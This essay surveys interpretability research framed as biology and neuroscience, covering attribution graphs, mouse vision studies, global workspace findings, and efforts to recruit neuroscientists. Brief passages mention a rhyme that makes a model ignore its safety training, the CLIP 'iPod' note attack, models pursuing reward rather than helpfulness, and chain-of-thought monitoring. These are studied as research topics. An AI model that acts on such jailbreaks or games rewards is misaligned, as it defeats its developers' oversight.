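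The stand-in doesn't reproduce the original exactly. For each prompt, the team adds error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real layers, and copies the original model's attention patterns unchanged. With both fixed, the input to any feature t is, apart from a constant, a simple sum:

input to t = Σ aₛ wₛₜ

Here s runs over the earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error nodes, aₛ is how active each one is, and wₛₜ is the strength of its path to t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t is a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for Texas, active at 4 with a path of strength 0.5, contributes 2 to it. A feature that promotes the names of capitals, active at 3 with a path of strength 1, contributes 3. If the error nodes contribute another 0.5, the total is 5.5, and a researcher can see that one eleventh of it is unexplained.

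An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt. Hundreds of features may be active at each token, so a program works backwards from the output and discards features that contributed little to it. Researchers label the remaining features by reading the text that activates them, then group related ones by hand.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised it. In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas. One of these responds to text about the state's law and government, and another, Batson told the students, responds to phrases such as "everything's bigger in Texas". Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the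 names of capitals. These and the Texas features both activate features that promote "Austin".

So far this is a hypothesis about the stand-in. The team fixed their labels and groups, then tested the hypothesis by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the features that promote capitals barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, recorded the California features, and substituted them for the Texas features while the model processed the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". According to Batson, features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

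These experiments are good evidence for an intermediate step, but that evidence has limits. The team's method of intervening guarantees that some effects in earlier layers will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which are not guaranteed to match. The interventions are also strong. The team suppresses a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, and substitutes that were not US states needed a stronger intervention. Such experiments can show that a group of features can control the answer without showing how much the group usually contributes.

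Someone watching the lecture online asked whether the explanation was too complicated, since "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together on the internet. Batson replied that "Dallas" and "Houston" do too, yet the model doesn't answer "Houston". He conceded that the objection was partly right, since the ungrammatical prompt "the capital of Dallas is" also produces "Austin", and the graph connects Dallas to Austin directly as well as through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call this arrangement, in which a direct path and an indirect one have the same effect, a coherent feedforward loop. Biologists often find such loops in living systems.

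### What turned up, and how often

The Dallas result confirms something a reader might have guessed, so the team's work on addition better shows the value of looking without a hypothesis. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum along one pathway, finds its last digit along another, and then combines the two. When the researchers prompted the model to explain how it got 95, its answer gave the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. The last digit depends on a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The team searched for other text that activated this feature and found tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references, where no addition is written out.

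One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and the model was about to predict 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Batson told the students he found this example moving because the model had learned a bit of arithmetic and used it in many places.

Batson built the lecture around puzzles of this kind. He began with a model that contradicted itself about whether 2024 was a leap year, and with AI images of people with too many fingers. He then challenged three beliefs about language models: that they only match patterns in their training data, that their reasoning is shallow, and that they work one word at a time. He countered the last belief with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the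 line break, before the second line begins, and if the researchers suppress "rabbit", the model writes a line that ends in "habit". He argued, without bringing up catastrophe, that the work matters for reliability, because as models improve, their mistakes move to places where people can no longer check them.

The examples come from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Batson told the students that he and his colleagues could see some non-trivial part of what was happening in about 40%, which is a weaker standard. Even for the couplets, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features. They say that each successful case captures a small fraction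 of the model's mechanisms and that the tools' limits bias the sample. They also say their most consistent finding is that even simple responses involve complex mechanisms.

Biologists, too, have long preferred organisms that are easy to study. But a geneticist who works on fruit flies knows which species the results come from, whereas researchers who can explain a quarter of their prompts don't know whether the rest involve the same sort of mechanism. The method is at least quick to try. A graph takes about a minute of a researcher's time to start, according to Batson, and when it works, the overall picture is usually clear within an hour or two.

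Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. They caution against taking this comparison too literally, because features, unlike cells, don't yet have a precise definition.

### How the framing spread

Olah's phrase about growing models, which Amodei had borrowed, is now often explained by comparison with plants. In Batson's version, the network's architecture is a scaffold, the data are nutrients, and the model grows towards lower error as a plant grows towards the sun. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) says the work can feel more like gardening than engineering, and quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg on the gardener who plants, waters and weeds a tomato without knowing how a tomato plant works. Anthropic's post for general readers, *Tracing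 the thoughts of a large language model*, makes the same point without the analogy, saying that models learn their own strategies during training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us". *Interpretability through two lenses* uses a sourdough starter and a bonsai as comparisons, and already calls the idea a trope.

Researchers have extended the biological framing to how a network develops. In 2021 Olah suggested that studying a network over the course of training would amount to developmental anatomy. In 2025 Wang and colleagues published *Embryology of a Language Model*, which attracted attention for a plot that looks like an embryo. The shape of such a plot depends on how researchers project many dimensions onto a page, so the resemblance isn't evidence that models develop as animals do.

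A January 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review, *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*, brought the framing to a wide audience. The feature, as reposted by Lifeboat Foundation, opens by imagining a medium-sized model printed on paper, which would cover about 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco. Batson told the magazine that his work was "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics", according to Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*. The feature also reports, as Jeffrey summarises in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, that Anthropic researchers found a model used different internal mechanisms for "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red", instead of checking both against a single store of facts. That might help to explain how a model can contradict itself.

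The comparisons became looser as other outlets repeated them. Futurism likens a sparse autoencoder to an organoid, a miniature organ grown in a laboratory. That comparison would better suit the stand-in model behind an attribution graph, because an autoencoder only splits up another model's activity. Both summaries also include chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the notes a model writes while working on a problem. This method isn't especially biological, though it may be a good way to catch misbehaviour. Someone who came to the field through such coverage could reasonably think that "biology" meant any study of a model that its makers don't understand.

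### Laws instead of parts

Others answer Batson's contrast with physics by defending physics as the better guide. *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that the biological approach adds to the complexity it is supposed to reduce. Researchers start with billions of weights, attach extra networks to the model, and obtain millions of features that need labels and can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. The essay recommends following thermodynamics, in which physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking each molecule. Its author hopes for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models, and later explained that this meant a general guiding principle, comparable to the rule that perpetual motion is impossible.

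The programme can already work with regularities such as scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power increase. The similarities between whole networks may be another. The present evidence for universality supports the physicists' approach better than the biologists', because a catalogue of parts holds across networks only if they all divide their activity into the same parts, and a law about the overall shape of that activity doesn't require this.

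One reader of the essay replied that the danger may lie in the messy detail. If a one-sentence rhyme can get an advanced model to ignore its safety training, a theory that averages over millions of weights will miss the event that people need to prevent. Developers also adjust models through small, local changes, and a quantity like temperature is probably too coarse to guide those changes. This objection is strong for anyone trying to prevent failures. It is weaker for a physicist who wants to know why differently designed models end up alike, since the gas laws are worth knowing even though they can't predict a molecule's path.

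The same reader thought the essay had drawn the contrast too sharply, because physicists also study abrupt changes such as phase transitions and some biologists use the mathematics of statistical physics. The author agreed that it was mostly an analogy. Olah had earlier suggested how the two approaches could work together. The ideal gas law is accurate until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen requires a theory of molecules. In the same way, a detailed account of circuits might explain the exceptions to a scaling law. His example is the induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. When induction heads form during training, they can produce a bump in the otherwise smooth curve of a language model's error. Olah thinks they are also likely to explain a bump in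 the original scaling-law results.

The two framings should appeal to different temperaments. An anatomist or a systems biologist is used to spending months on one mechanism that may have no counterpart elsewhere, and can treat an exception as a finding. A theorist who wants a few equations may see the same work as mere cataloguing. A self-described theoretical physicist commented under the essay that physicists were becoming more interested because they could see that their methods would be useful, and because language models are complex systems that are very easy to experiment on. That is one person's impression, and people's training doesn't always match the framing they prefer. Batson, who insists that the work is biology, has a background in pure mathematics. Amodei, who helped popularise the idea that models are grown, had a physicist as a doctoral co-adviser, William Bialek, who is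 known for applying statistical mechanics in other fields.

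## The neuroscience of networks: what neuroscientists are offered and how they have answered

Neuroscientists look like natural recruits for interpretability. They already try to work out what large numbers of connected neurons compute, and they invented several of the experiments that interpretability researchers use. Olah had them in mind as early as 2019, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The field can offer them easier experiments. Olah listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), and a neuroscientist could read the list as a reason to join the field. Olah, who studies artificial networks, admitted in this short note that he knew little about actual neuroscience. He urged researchers to exploit the advantages of artificial networks "as ruthlessly as possible" because brilliant neuroscientists had only started to understand the brain after decades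 of work.

### What the same experiment costs in a mouse

A study of mouse vision illustrates the difference. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) investigated which images excite individual neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They used mice whose neurons carry a fluorescent marker of activity. They anaesthetised each mouse, made a 4-millimetre opening in its skull, and later fixed its head above a treadmill while a laser microscope recorded thousands of neurons. The mouse saw 5,100 photographs, 100 of them ten times, for half a second each time with a short grey gap after each. At that pace a session lasts about an hour and a half.

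Olah says it is not unusual to have recordings of every neuron in an artificial network for millions of images. Showing a mouse one million images would take more than ten days without a break. The artificial recordings also contain no noise, the neurons don't tire, and a researcher who forgot to record something can go back and record it.

Returning to the same neuron in an animal is hard. To find the same neurons again the next day, Ding and colleagues had to image the tissue in planes only 5 micrometres apart and match the cells. Eventually the probes come out or the animal dies, and no other laboratory can study that neuron. Olah and his colleagues, by contrast, all work on one copy of InceptionV1. They know it so well that when a researcher elsewhere tweeted pictures made with the network, Olah could tell by eye which neurons that researcher had used.

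Neuroscientists have worked hard to map the connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain. Even a complete map would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits, whereas researchers can read every weight in an artificial network. Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex with electron-microscope reconstructions of their connections. They needed neurons in one part of the primary visual cortex that had a matching reconstruction, responded reliably and had responses that a model predicted accurately. That left 19 neurons whose outgoing connections they could study, in 706 connected pairs.

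Image networks also contain far fewer distinct neurons than brains do. Each neuron has many copies that use the same weights to detect the same thing elsewhere in the image, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early vision, against roughly 150 million neurons in human V1. This advantage has weakened more than the others. Language models also reuse their weights, at every position in a text, but a team that has found 30 million features in a model can't study them one by one.

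The next advantage is feature visualization, which means creating an image that excites a particular neuron. This requires calculating how each pixel affects the neuron, which nobody can do for a living cell. Ding and colleagues therefore trained an artificial network overnight to predict how a mouse's neurons would respond, used this stand-in to create the images, and showed them to the mouse the next day. Olah doubted that earlier experiments of this kind could establish what a neuron responds to, because an image might contain something that excites the stand-in but isn't needed to excite the living neuron.

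Neuroscientists can use optogenetics, which Olah calls a major advance, to temporarily silence neurons or force them to fire. The same is trivial in an artificial network, where researchers can also change a single connection. Olah cites Hilton and colleagues, who made a game-playing system blind to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact, and Bau and colleagues, who removed trees from generated pictures by switching off neurons.

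Olah also sees a moral advantage in studying artificial networks. He cares intensely about animals and is glad not to have to decide, for each experiment, whether the benefit justifies the suffering. He also doesn't need an ethics board's permission. Ding and colleagues needed approval from an animal care committee, and they used 17 mice for the imaging alone. But Olah thinks people should ask whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration themselves. If they did, this advantage would shrink.

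### Perfect access to a chip

Most of these advantages concern access, and two older papers warn that access may not lead to understanding. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) described his own field, the study of apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and he thought the reviewers were as confused and overwhelmed as the authors. He asked how his colleagues would repair a broken radio.

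Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, retell one of Lazebnik's imagined experiments, in which biologists shoot metal particles at many identical radios from short range and note which damaged parts go with which faults. This would produce a long list of parts that matter without explaining how a radio turns a signal into music. Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could fix the radio.

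Jonas and Kording carried out a real experiment in the same spirit on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know exactly how it works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its roughly 3,500 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as an animal's behaviours, simulated ten seconds of each, and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

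They began by jamming each transistor in turn and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 were essential to only one game. These transistors help perform simple operations such as addition and are not specific to that game, though a careless investigator might call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

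Other methods gave results that were just as lifelike and not much more helpful:

- **Tuning curves.** Jonas and Kording plotted how often transistors switched on against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few had strong preferences, much as neurons in the visual cortex do. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness.
- **Rhythms.** When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found oscillations that looked like brain recordings. The particular frequencies were by-products of the computation.
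- **Influence between regions.** A statistical test of whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another found some true connections. It also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed a real influence on the registers.
- **Summaries of the whole chip.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but knowing about them explains little of how the chip processes information.

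No method revealed how transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up an arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could not understand the brain with their current methods even if they had unlimited data.

The chip that Jonas and Kording studied already had most of the advantages on Olah's list, which weakens the usual reply that networks allow far better controlled experiments than brains do. They could record every transistor, knew all the connections, could damage any part, and could study the same noiseless chip as often as they liked. If their methods failed under those conditions, easy access to a network does not guarantee success.

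A better reply starts from their own explanation of the failure, which is that they could only run whole games, so each piece of damage affected many computations at once. They say they would have learned more from the damage if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often do something close to this because they control the input. For example, Cammarata and colleagues could rotate a drawn curve and change nothing else, and Lindsey and colleagues could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" without changing the rest of the sentence.

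Researchers can also test an explanation of a network by building what it describes. Jonas and Kording mention the demanding standard of describing part of a system so accurately that an artificial replacement could do its job. Cammarata and colleagues came close to meeting this standard for curve detection. They wrote the neurons' weights by hand and, as Olah notes, spliced the result into a model.

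The warning applies more strongly to methods that work automatically on large models. Jonas and Kording want neuroscientists to test their tools on systems they already understand. Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders this way, using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four designs reproduced most of the variation in the data but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features. Heap and colleagues found that features from networks with random weights could score about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. Like the tuned transistors, such features can look meaningful and still be a poor guide to the mechanism. Better control therefore answers the warning for a small circuit that someone has taken apart and rebuilt, but much less well for a list of millions of features.

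A chip may also be an unfair test, since it has neat modules only because engineers put them there. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain. Nobody knows this about trained networks either, so when a method finds no adder in a language model, there may be none to find. Jonas and Kording agree that a brain is not a processor, but they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. They also suggest that if the brain learns by anything like gradient descent, the difficulty of explaining artificial networks is a bad sign for neuroscience.

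### A detector first seen in a network

Neuroscientists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals, so they learned little about brains from the curve detectors in artificial networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen detectors in a single early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might use artificial networks to predict a feature that biologists would later find in a brain, and they mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. A successful prediction would be better evidence for universality than a resemblance between two things that researchers already knew about.

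Ding and colleagues have since reported something similar in mice. For each neuron, they created 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still exciting the neuron strongly, as predicted by the stand-in. For many neurons, one part of the image always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any patch of a particular texture. In 77% of the neurons they analysed, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern.

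Ding and colleagues say this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that both help find object boundaries. Andreas Tolias, a member of the team, said in a statement from the University of Göttingen that differences in texture and fineness are the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background. Interpretability researchers had already guessed that the detectors in InceptionV1 served much the same purpose.

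Experiments on live mice support the division into two parts. Images designed with a fixed pattern and a variable texture produced 86% of the response to the original images, while images made from a single texture produced only 31%. Blanking out the fixed pattern in a neuron's best image reduced the response to 74% of its original level, and blanking out the texture reduced it to 33%. These results partly answer Olah's doubt, because they show that the living neurons, and not only the stand-in, respond to both parts.

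The evidence about boundaries relies more on the stand-in. In one test, the team took photographs of birds and replaced both the bird and the background with stripes. The stand-in predicted that almost all the neurons (99.1%) would prefer an image that contained a boundary, and that for 39.2% the two sides of the preferred boundary would differ only in how fine the stripes were. The stand-in is a small image network of the same general type as InceptionV1, so it may have contributed to the resemblance. The team got similar images when it changed the stand-in's design, which makes this less likely.

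The two kinds of detector also differ. The mouse neurons are distinctive because one part tolerates changes in position, whereas researchers identified the InceptionV1 neurons by the contrast between fine and coarse detail. Ding and colleagues also weren't testing the prediction. They chose a method that let them assume as little as possible about what the neurons would respond to most strongly, and they discuss the resemblance only after presenting their results. The finding therefore partly confirms the hope in *Zoom In*. It gives neuroscientists who want to understand vision a reason to read about artificial networks, but not much reason to change fields.

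### A theory of consciousness tried out on Claude

Anthropic has also borrowed a theory from neuroscience. Its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) begins by observing that our brains adjust our posture and breathing without our noticing, while we can describe and reason about a mental image or a plan. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars first proposed, offers an explanation for this difference. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

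Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's best-known neural version, describe the research in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic began with one property of conscious information, that people can report it. They built the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures how strongly a pattern of activity inside the model influences the words the model may later produce. The tool averages this influence over many contexts to exclude patterns that affect a word in only one situation. The remaining patterns, which the researchers call the J-space, account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activity.

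The researchers then found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also uses these patterns to reason. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But the swap did not change its routine prediction of the next word, so it still continued the text in Spanish.

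The eminent neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" and say that such a swap "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They confirm the value of the advantage Olah had claimed for interventions.

They also found important differences from the brain. When people see a stimulus near the limit of visibility, brain activity either spreads suddenly and sustains itself or quickly dies away. The first version of Anthropic's results had not shown this all-or-nothing response in Claude. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Finally, brain activity keeps circulating by itself, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, although the words it writes feed back into the next step.

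Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests, including asking the model to hold two concepts in mind at once. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, and the team added new analyses, partly in response. When the evidence was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. Holding a concept in mind made Claude moderately worse at arithmetic. The 25 concepts overlapped a good deal and expressed only about six coherent ideas. A neuroscientist used to waiting months for an experiment may find this quick exchange more persuasive than Olah's list.

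The commentary is still a friendly assessment. Anthropic invited it, and Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the result because it supports their own theory. Anthropic published it with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the others, by Neel Nanda, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on another model.

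Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes about consciousness, is much more hostile. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. If researchers identify the J-space by what the model can report, they can't use its reports as independent evidence that the J-space tracks consciousness. This is a problem for claims about experience, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything. The problem is less serious for the finding that the model uses the same patterns for reporting and for reasoning, which the swaps tested directly.

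Dehaene and Naccache urge caution about comparing Claude with a human mind, partly because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. But their theory originally predicted that particular cells would carry conscious information, whereas the J-space uses the same units that carry everything else. Because of this difference, they now want researchers to check which arrangement the prefrontal cortex uses.

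### The keynote in Lisbon

Olah made the case to neuroscientists in a keynote at the 2026 meeting of Cosyne, the annual Computational and Systems Neuroscience conference, which drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. He had planned to travel but spoke by video because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by a neuroscientist who attended, describes the keynote and its reception. Olah asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so the attendee had to rely on notes taken in the dark.

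Olah said that AI had put the world in too precarious a position for him to give a standard keynote. He told the audience they had "two to three years" to influence AI's impact. The attendee could not remember what he said would happen after that. He then listed his worries: failures to align AI with human values, AI-powered weapons, extreme authoritarian governments, mental health disasters, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He had raised the last of these five years earlier, in an aside to his note.

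In the technical part that followed, Olah argued against dismissing language models as mere prediction machines, since a system eventually has to understand something to keep predicting better. He also described research at Anthropic on patterns of activity that correspond to emotions such as sadness and calm, which engineers can turn up or down. The attendee found this the most interesting part of the talk. Surprisingly, the model represents whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, rather than keeping a continuous record of each person's feelings.

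Throughout the talk, Olah told his listeners that as neuroscientists they could help explain what AI companies were making. According to the attendee, he reasoned that brains and language models both have neurons and that language models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. At the end, Olah returned to the two-to-three-year window. He showed a photograph of the physicist Enrico Fermi with his family as refugees in 1939 and said he felt a certain kinship with him.

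The attendee doesn't think the talk went over well. During the keynote, someone a few rows ahead showed a neighbour a picture of a cat. The audience applauded an openly antagonistic question, and people later posted memes in the conference chat. One person said at dinner that the memes were in poor taste and that Olah had seemed stressed.

This can't show whether the natural-science pitch failed, because Olah combined it with the catastrophe argument. The post doesn't say what the hostile question was about, so people might have applauded out of anger at the warnings, dislike of AI companies, or doubts about the science. No other eyewitness account appears to be public. Stephen Downes recommends the post on his website, but only as a reader who enjoyed it.

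The claim about a two-to-three-year window exasperated the attendee and made some AI researchers seem self-important, but the attendee thought the arguments for studying language models were correct. The attendee agreed that researchers can run far more tests on a model than on a mouse, and saw a similarity between the concepts Anthropic finds in its models and the cells in human brains that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston.

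The attendee objected that Olah had misjudged what the audience wanted. A decade ago, neuroscience attracted both people who wanted to understand intelligent systems and people who wanted to understand brains, and there was little need to tell them apart. Since then, many of those interested in intelligence have moved to AI research, which also has much more money. The people who remain tend to care about animals and brains for their own sake. The attendee is "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety".

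If that is right, Cosyne was a hard place to recruit, because many of the neuroscientists Olah's arguments would have persuaded had already left the field. Easier experiments would not be enough for those who stayed. They would also want the experiments to teach them something about brains, as the work on mouse vision and the global workspace may do.

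## How the pitch reaches researchers unmoved by catastrophe, and the evidence that it does

The idea of recruiting neuroscientists was seven years old by the time Olah spoke at Cosyne. Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* presents it as part of a plan to change machine learning as a whole. The post is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views, but it is the fullest public statement of how the natural-science pitch could recruit people.

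In Hubinger's account, most machine-learning researchers chase the best benchmark score and try things until something works. Olah wanted a field whose members understand a model before they improve it, and in which a large share of them study existing models instead of building new ones. He used bridges to explain why this would make AI safer. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see nothing to worry about in a bigger pile. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so. Similarly, if researchers normally understood at least part of a model, they might start to be alarmed by what they still didn't understand.

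People with no interest in safety can therefore contribute to the plan. A researcher who catalogues circuits out of curiosity still helps make it normal to understand how neural networks work.

### Converts and newcomers

Hubinger describes two ways to staff such a field: persuade existing machine-learning researchers to switch, or bring in new ones.

He lists three attractions for existing researchers. Only a few laboratories can afford to train the largest models, and interpretability would let everyone else stay relevant. The field was also so new that impressive results should come fairly easily over the next few years. Olah's kind of research also follows traditional scientific virtues, which motivate many people but are not much rewarded in machine learning.

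The newcomers would be neuroscientists and systems biologists. Many neuroscientists trace connections and pathways in animal brains, and systems biologists do similar work on proteins. Olah thought their standards of evidence, eye for recurring patterns and research intuition might help as much as machine learning expertise. Hubinger writes that in return they could expect funding, much easier experiments and publishable results that nobody had found yet.

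None of these attractions depends on the catastrophe argument, but several don't depend on curiosity either. Funding, quick publications and continued relevance are reasons to change jobs in any field. Easier experiments and unclaimed findings appeal to the ambitious as well as the curious. Only the appeal to scientific virtues clearly belongs to the natural-science pitch. So even if the plan had brought in many neuroscientists, that wouldn't show they had come to study a new kind of organism.

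Recruiting people who don't worry about AI could also do harm, since they may use what they learn to build more powerful systems. Hubinger says Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI to some extent. Olah's defence was that if researchers who understand their models can design better ones than automated search can, AI will advance faster, but the whole field will also adopt a more careful way of building it. If they can't, neither will happen. This defence is weaker for the recruits the pitch is meant to attract, because someone indifferent to safety could use interpretability to improve a model without ever using it to check what the model has learned.

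### A journal to make the work count

Researchers also need careers. According to Hubinger, universities hired, promoted and tenured machine learning researchers based on their conference papers, and reviewers judged those papers by whether they set a new record on a benchmark or, more rarely, proved a theorem. An article about ten curve detectors did neither. A young academic who accepted the pitch might do excellent work and still not get a job.

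Olah hoped that Distill would solve this problem. He and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, were its founding editors. Michael Nielsen, a member of the journal's steering committee, announced its launch on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Distill: An Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research* (2017), he wrote that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, "which will help authors receive academic credit". Hubinger calls the journal an "adapter" between the old way of judging research and the new one. It accepted visualizations and explanations as contributions, and it was enough like an ordinary journal for other researchers to cite it. Distill also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas.

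Kent Anderson, a writer for the publishing blog Scholarly Kitchen, thought the publication would need an editorial board and a layer of management if it wanted to be a true academic journal. Downes replied that people already took it seriously. Both may have had a point, because a hiring committee can ignore an article that thousands of people have read.

In July 2021 the editors suspended the journal, and it has not reopened. *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which Olah drafted with Nick Cammarata and two others, describes the plan to win academic credit and says "we no longer believe this theory of impact". The editors had come to think that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that publication in a journal would not persuade conservative ones. They also thought they had misjudged the main obstacle, which was that few people have both the scientific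 and design skills such an article needs, and that each article takes enormous effort. The editors were volunteers who had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early submissions, and several burned out.

This is strong testimony against that part of the plan because it comes from the people who ran it, but it is still an impression, and the editors give no figures on hiring or promotion. Interpretability may still earn credit at universities. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) compared citations in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. A random paper on interpretability and analysis was more likely than not to have more citations than a random paper from another area published in the same year. That category covers much more than circuits, and most of its papers take the usual form. The editors therefore failed at something narrower than winning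 credit for interpretability, since they could not make universities value an unusual kind of article by founding a journal for it.

Some academics may still resist the field. In 2025 Amodei wrote that mechanistic interpretability sometimes seems to meet "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He cited a report that a major machine-learning conference had rejected a very popular workshop, apparently on a pretext. He qualified the report with "if true", and he runs a company that competes with universities for these researchers.

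Companies offer a way around the problem. In his Stanford lecture, Batson described *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as a "100-page interactive blog post". An Anthropic employee can spend months on a project like that without worrying about whether a tenure committee will count it. But if company employees increasingly do this work, salary becomes another possible reason for joining the field.

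### The alien and the iPod

Olah made the pitch at length in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked what problem Olah's research was meant to solve. Olah began by pointing out that neural networks can do things nobody knows how to program directly, such as translating text very accurately. He asked listeners to imagine that an "alien organism" had landed on Earth and could do the same things. Biologists, he said, would fight one another to study it. He also gave a version for programmers, in which someone finds a mysterious program on the internet and everyone rushes to take it apart.

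When Wiblin then asked what was wrong with not understanding the systems, Olah talked about risk. He said that developers can test a model only in situations they think of, and that a model might do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as to get a reward rather than to help. Problems nobody had anticipated concerned him most. He raised these risks one answer after telling the alien story, but the story doesn't depend on them. Its biologists want to study the organism because of what it can do, and Olah never suggests that it might hurt them.

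One discovery from the interview could interest both a safety researcher and a biologist, for different reasons. Olah and his colleagues had been studying CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They found a neuron that responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Because the model responds to written words as well as images, a person can fool it. When researchers stuck a note with the word "iPod" on an apple, the model identified the apple as an iPod. Olah thought some people were exaggerating the danger, and he would not have been surprised if there were an easy fix. He cared more that a finding about neurons could lead to a concrete prediction about what the model would do.

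Olah also repeated two attractions from Hubinger's post. Once someone has trained a large model, many people can study it, so a researcher without a huge budget can still contribute. And anyone who looks carefully inside a network will probably find something nobody has seen before.

Another reason he gave was the hope that interpretability could help people keep understanding the world around them. He could imagine a future in which AI is safe and people live happily but have lost that understanding, and he found this sad. Someone could share his hope without expecting a disaster or caring much about neurons, so a survey that offered only "curiosity" and "risk" as answers would miss it.

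The interview provides little evidence of how the pitch works on skeptics, because 80,000 Hours makes its podcast for people interested in the world's most pressing problems. Wiblin introduced Olah as someone who had spent about eight years helping to solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. He also told listeners that Anthropic was hiring and that they didn't have to be AI researchers to work there.

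### Five features in two dimensions

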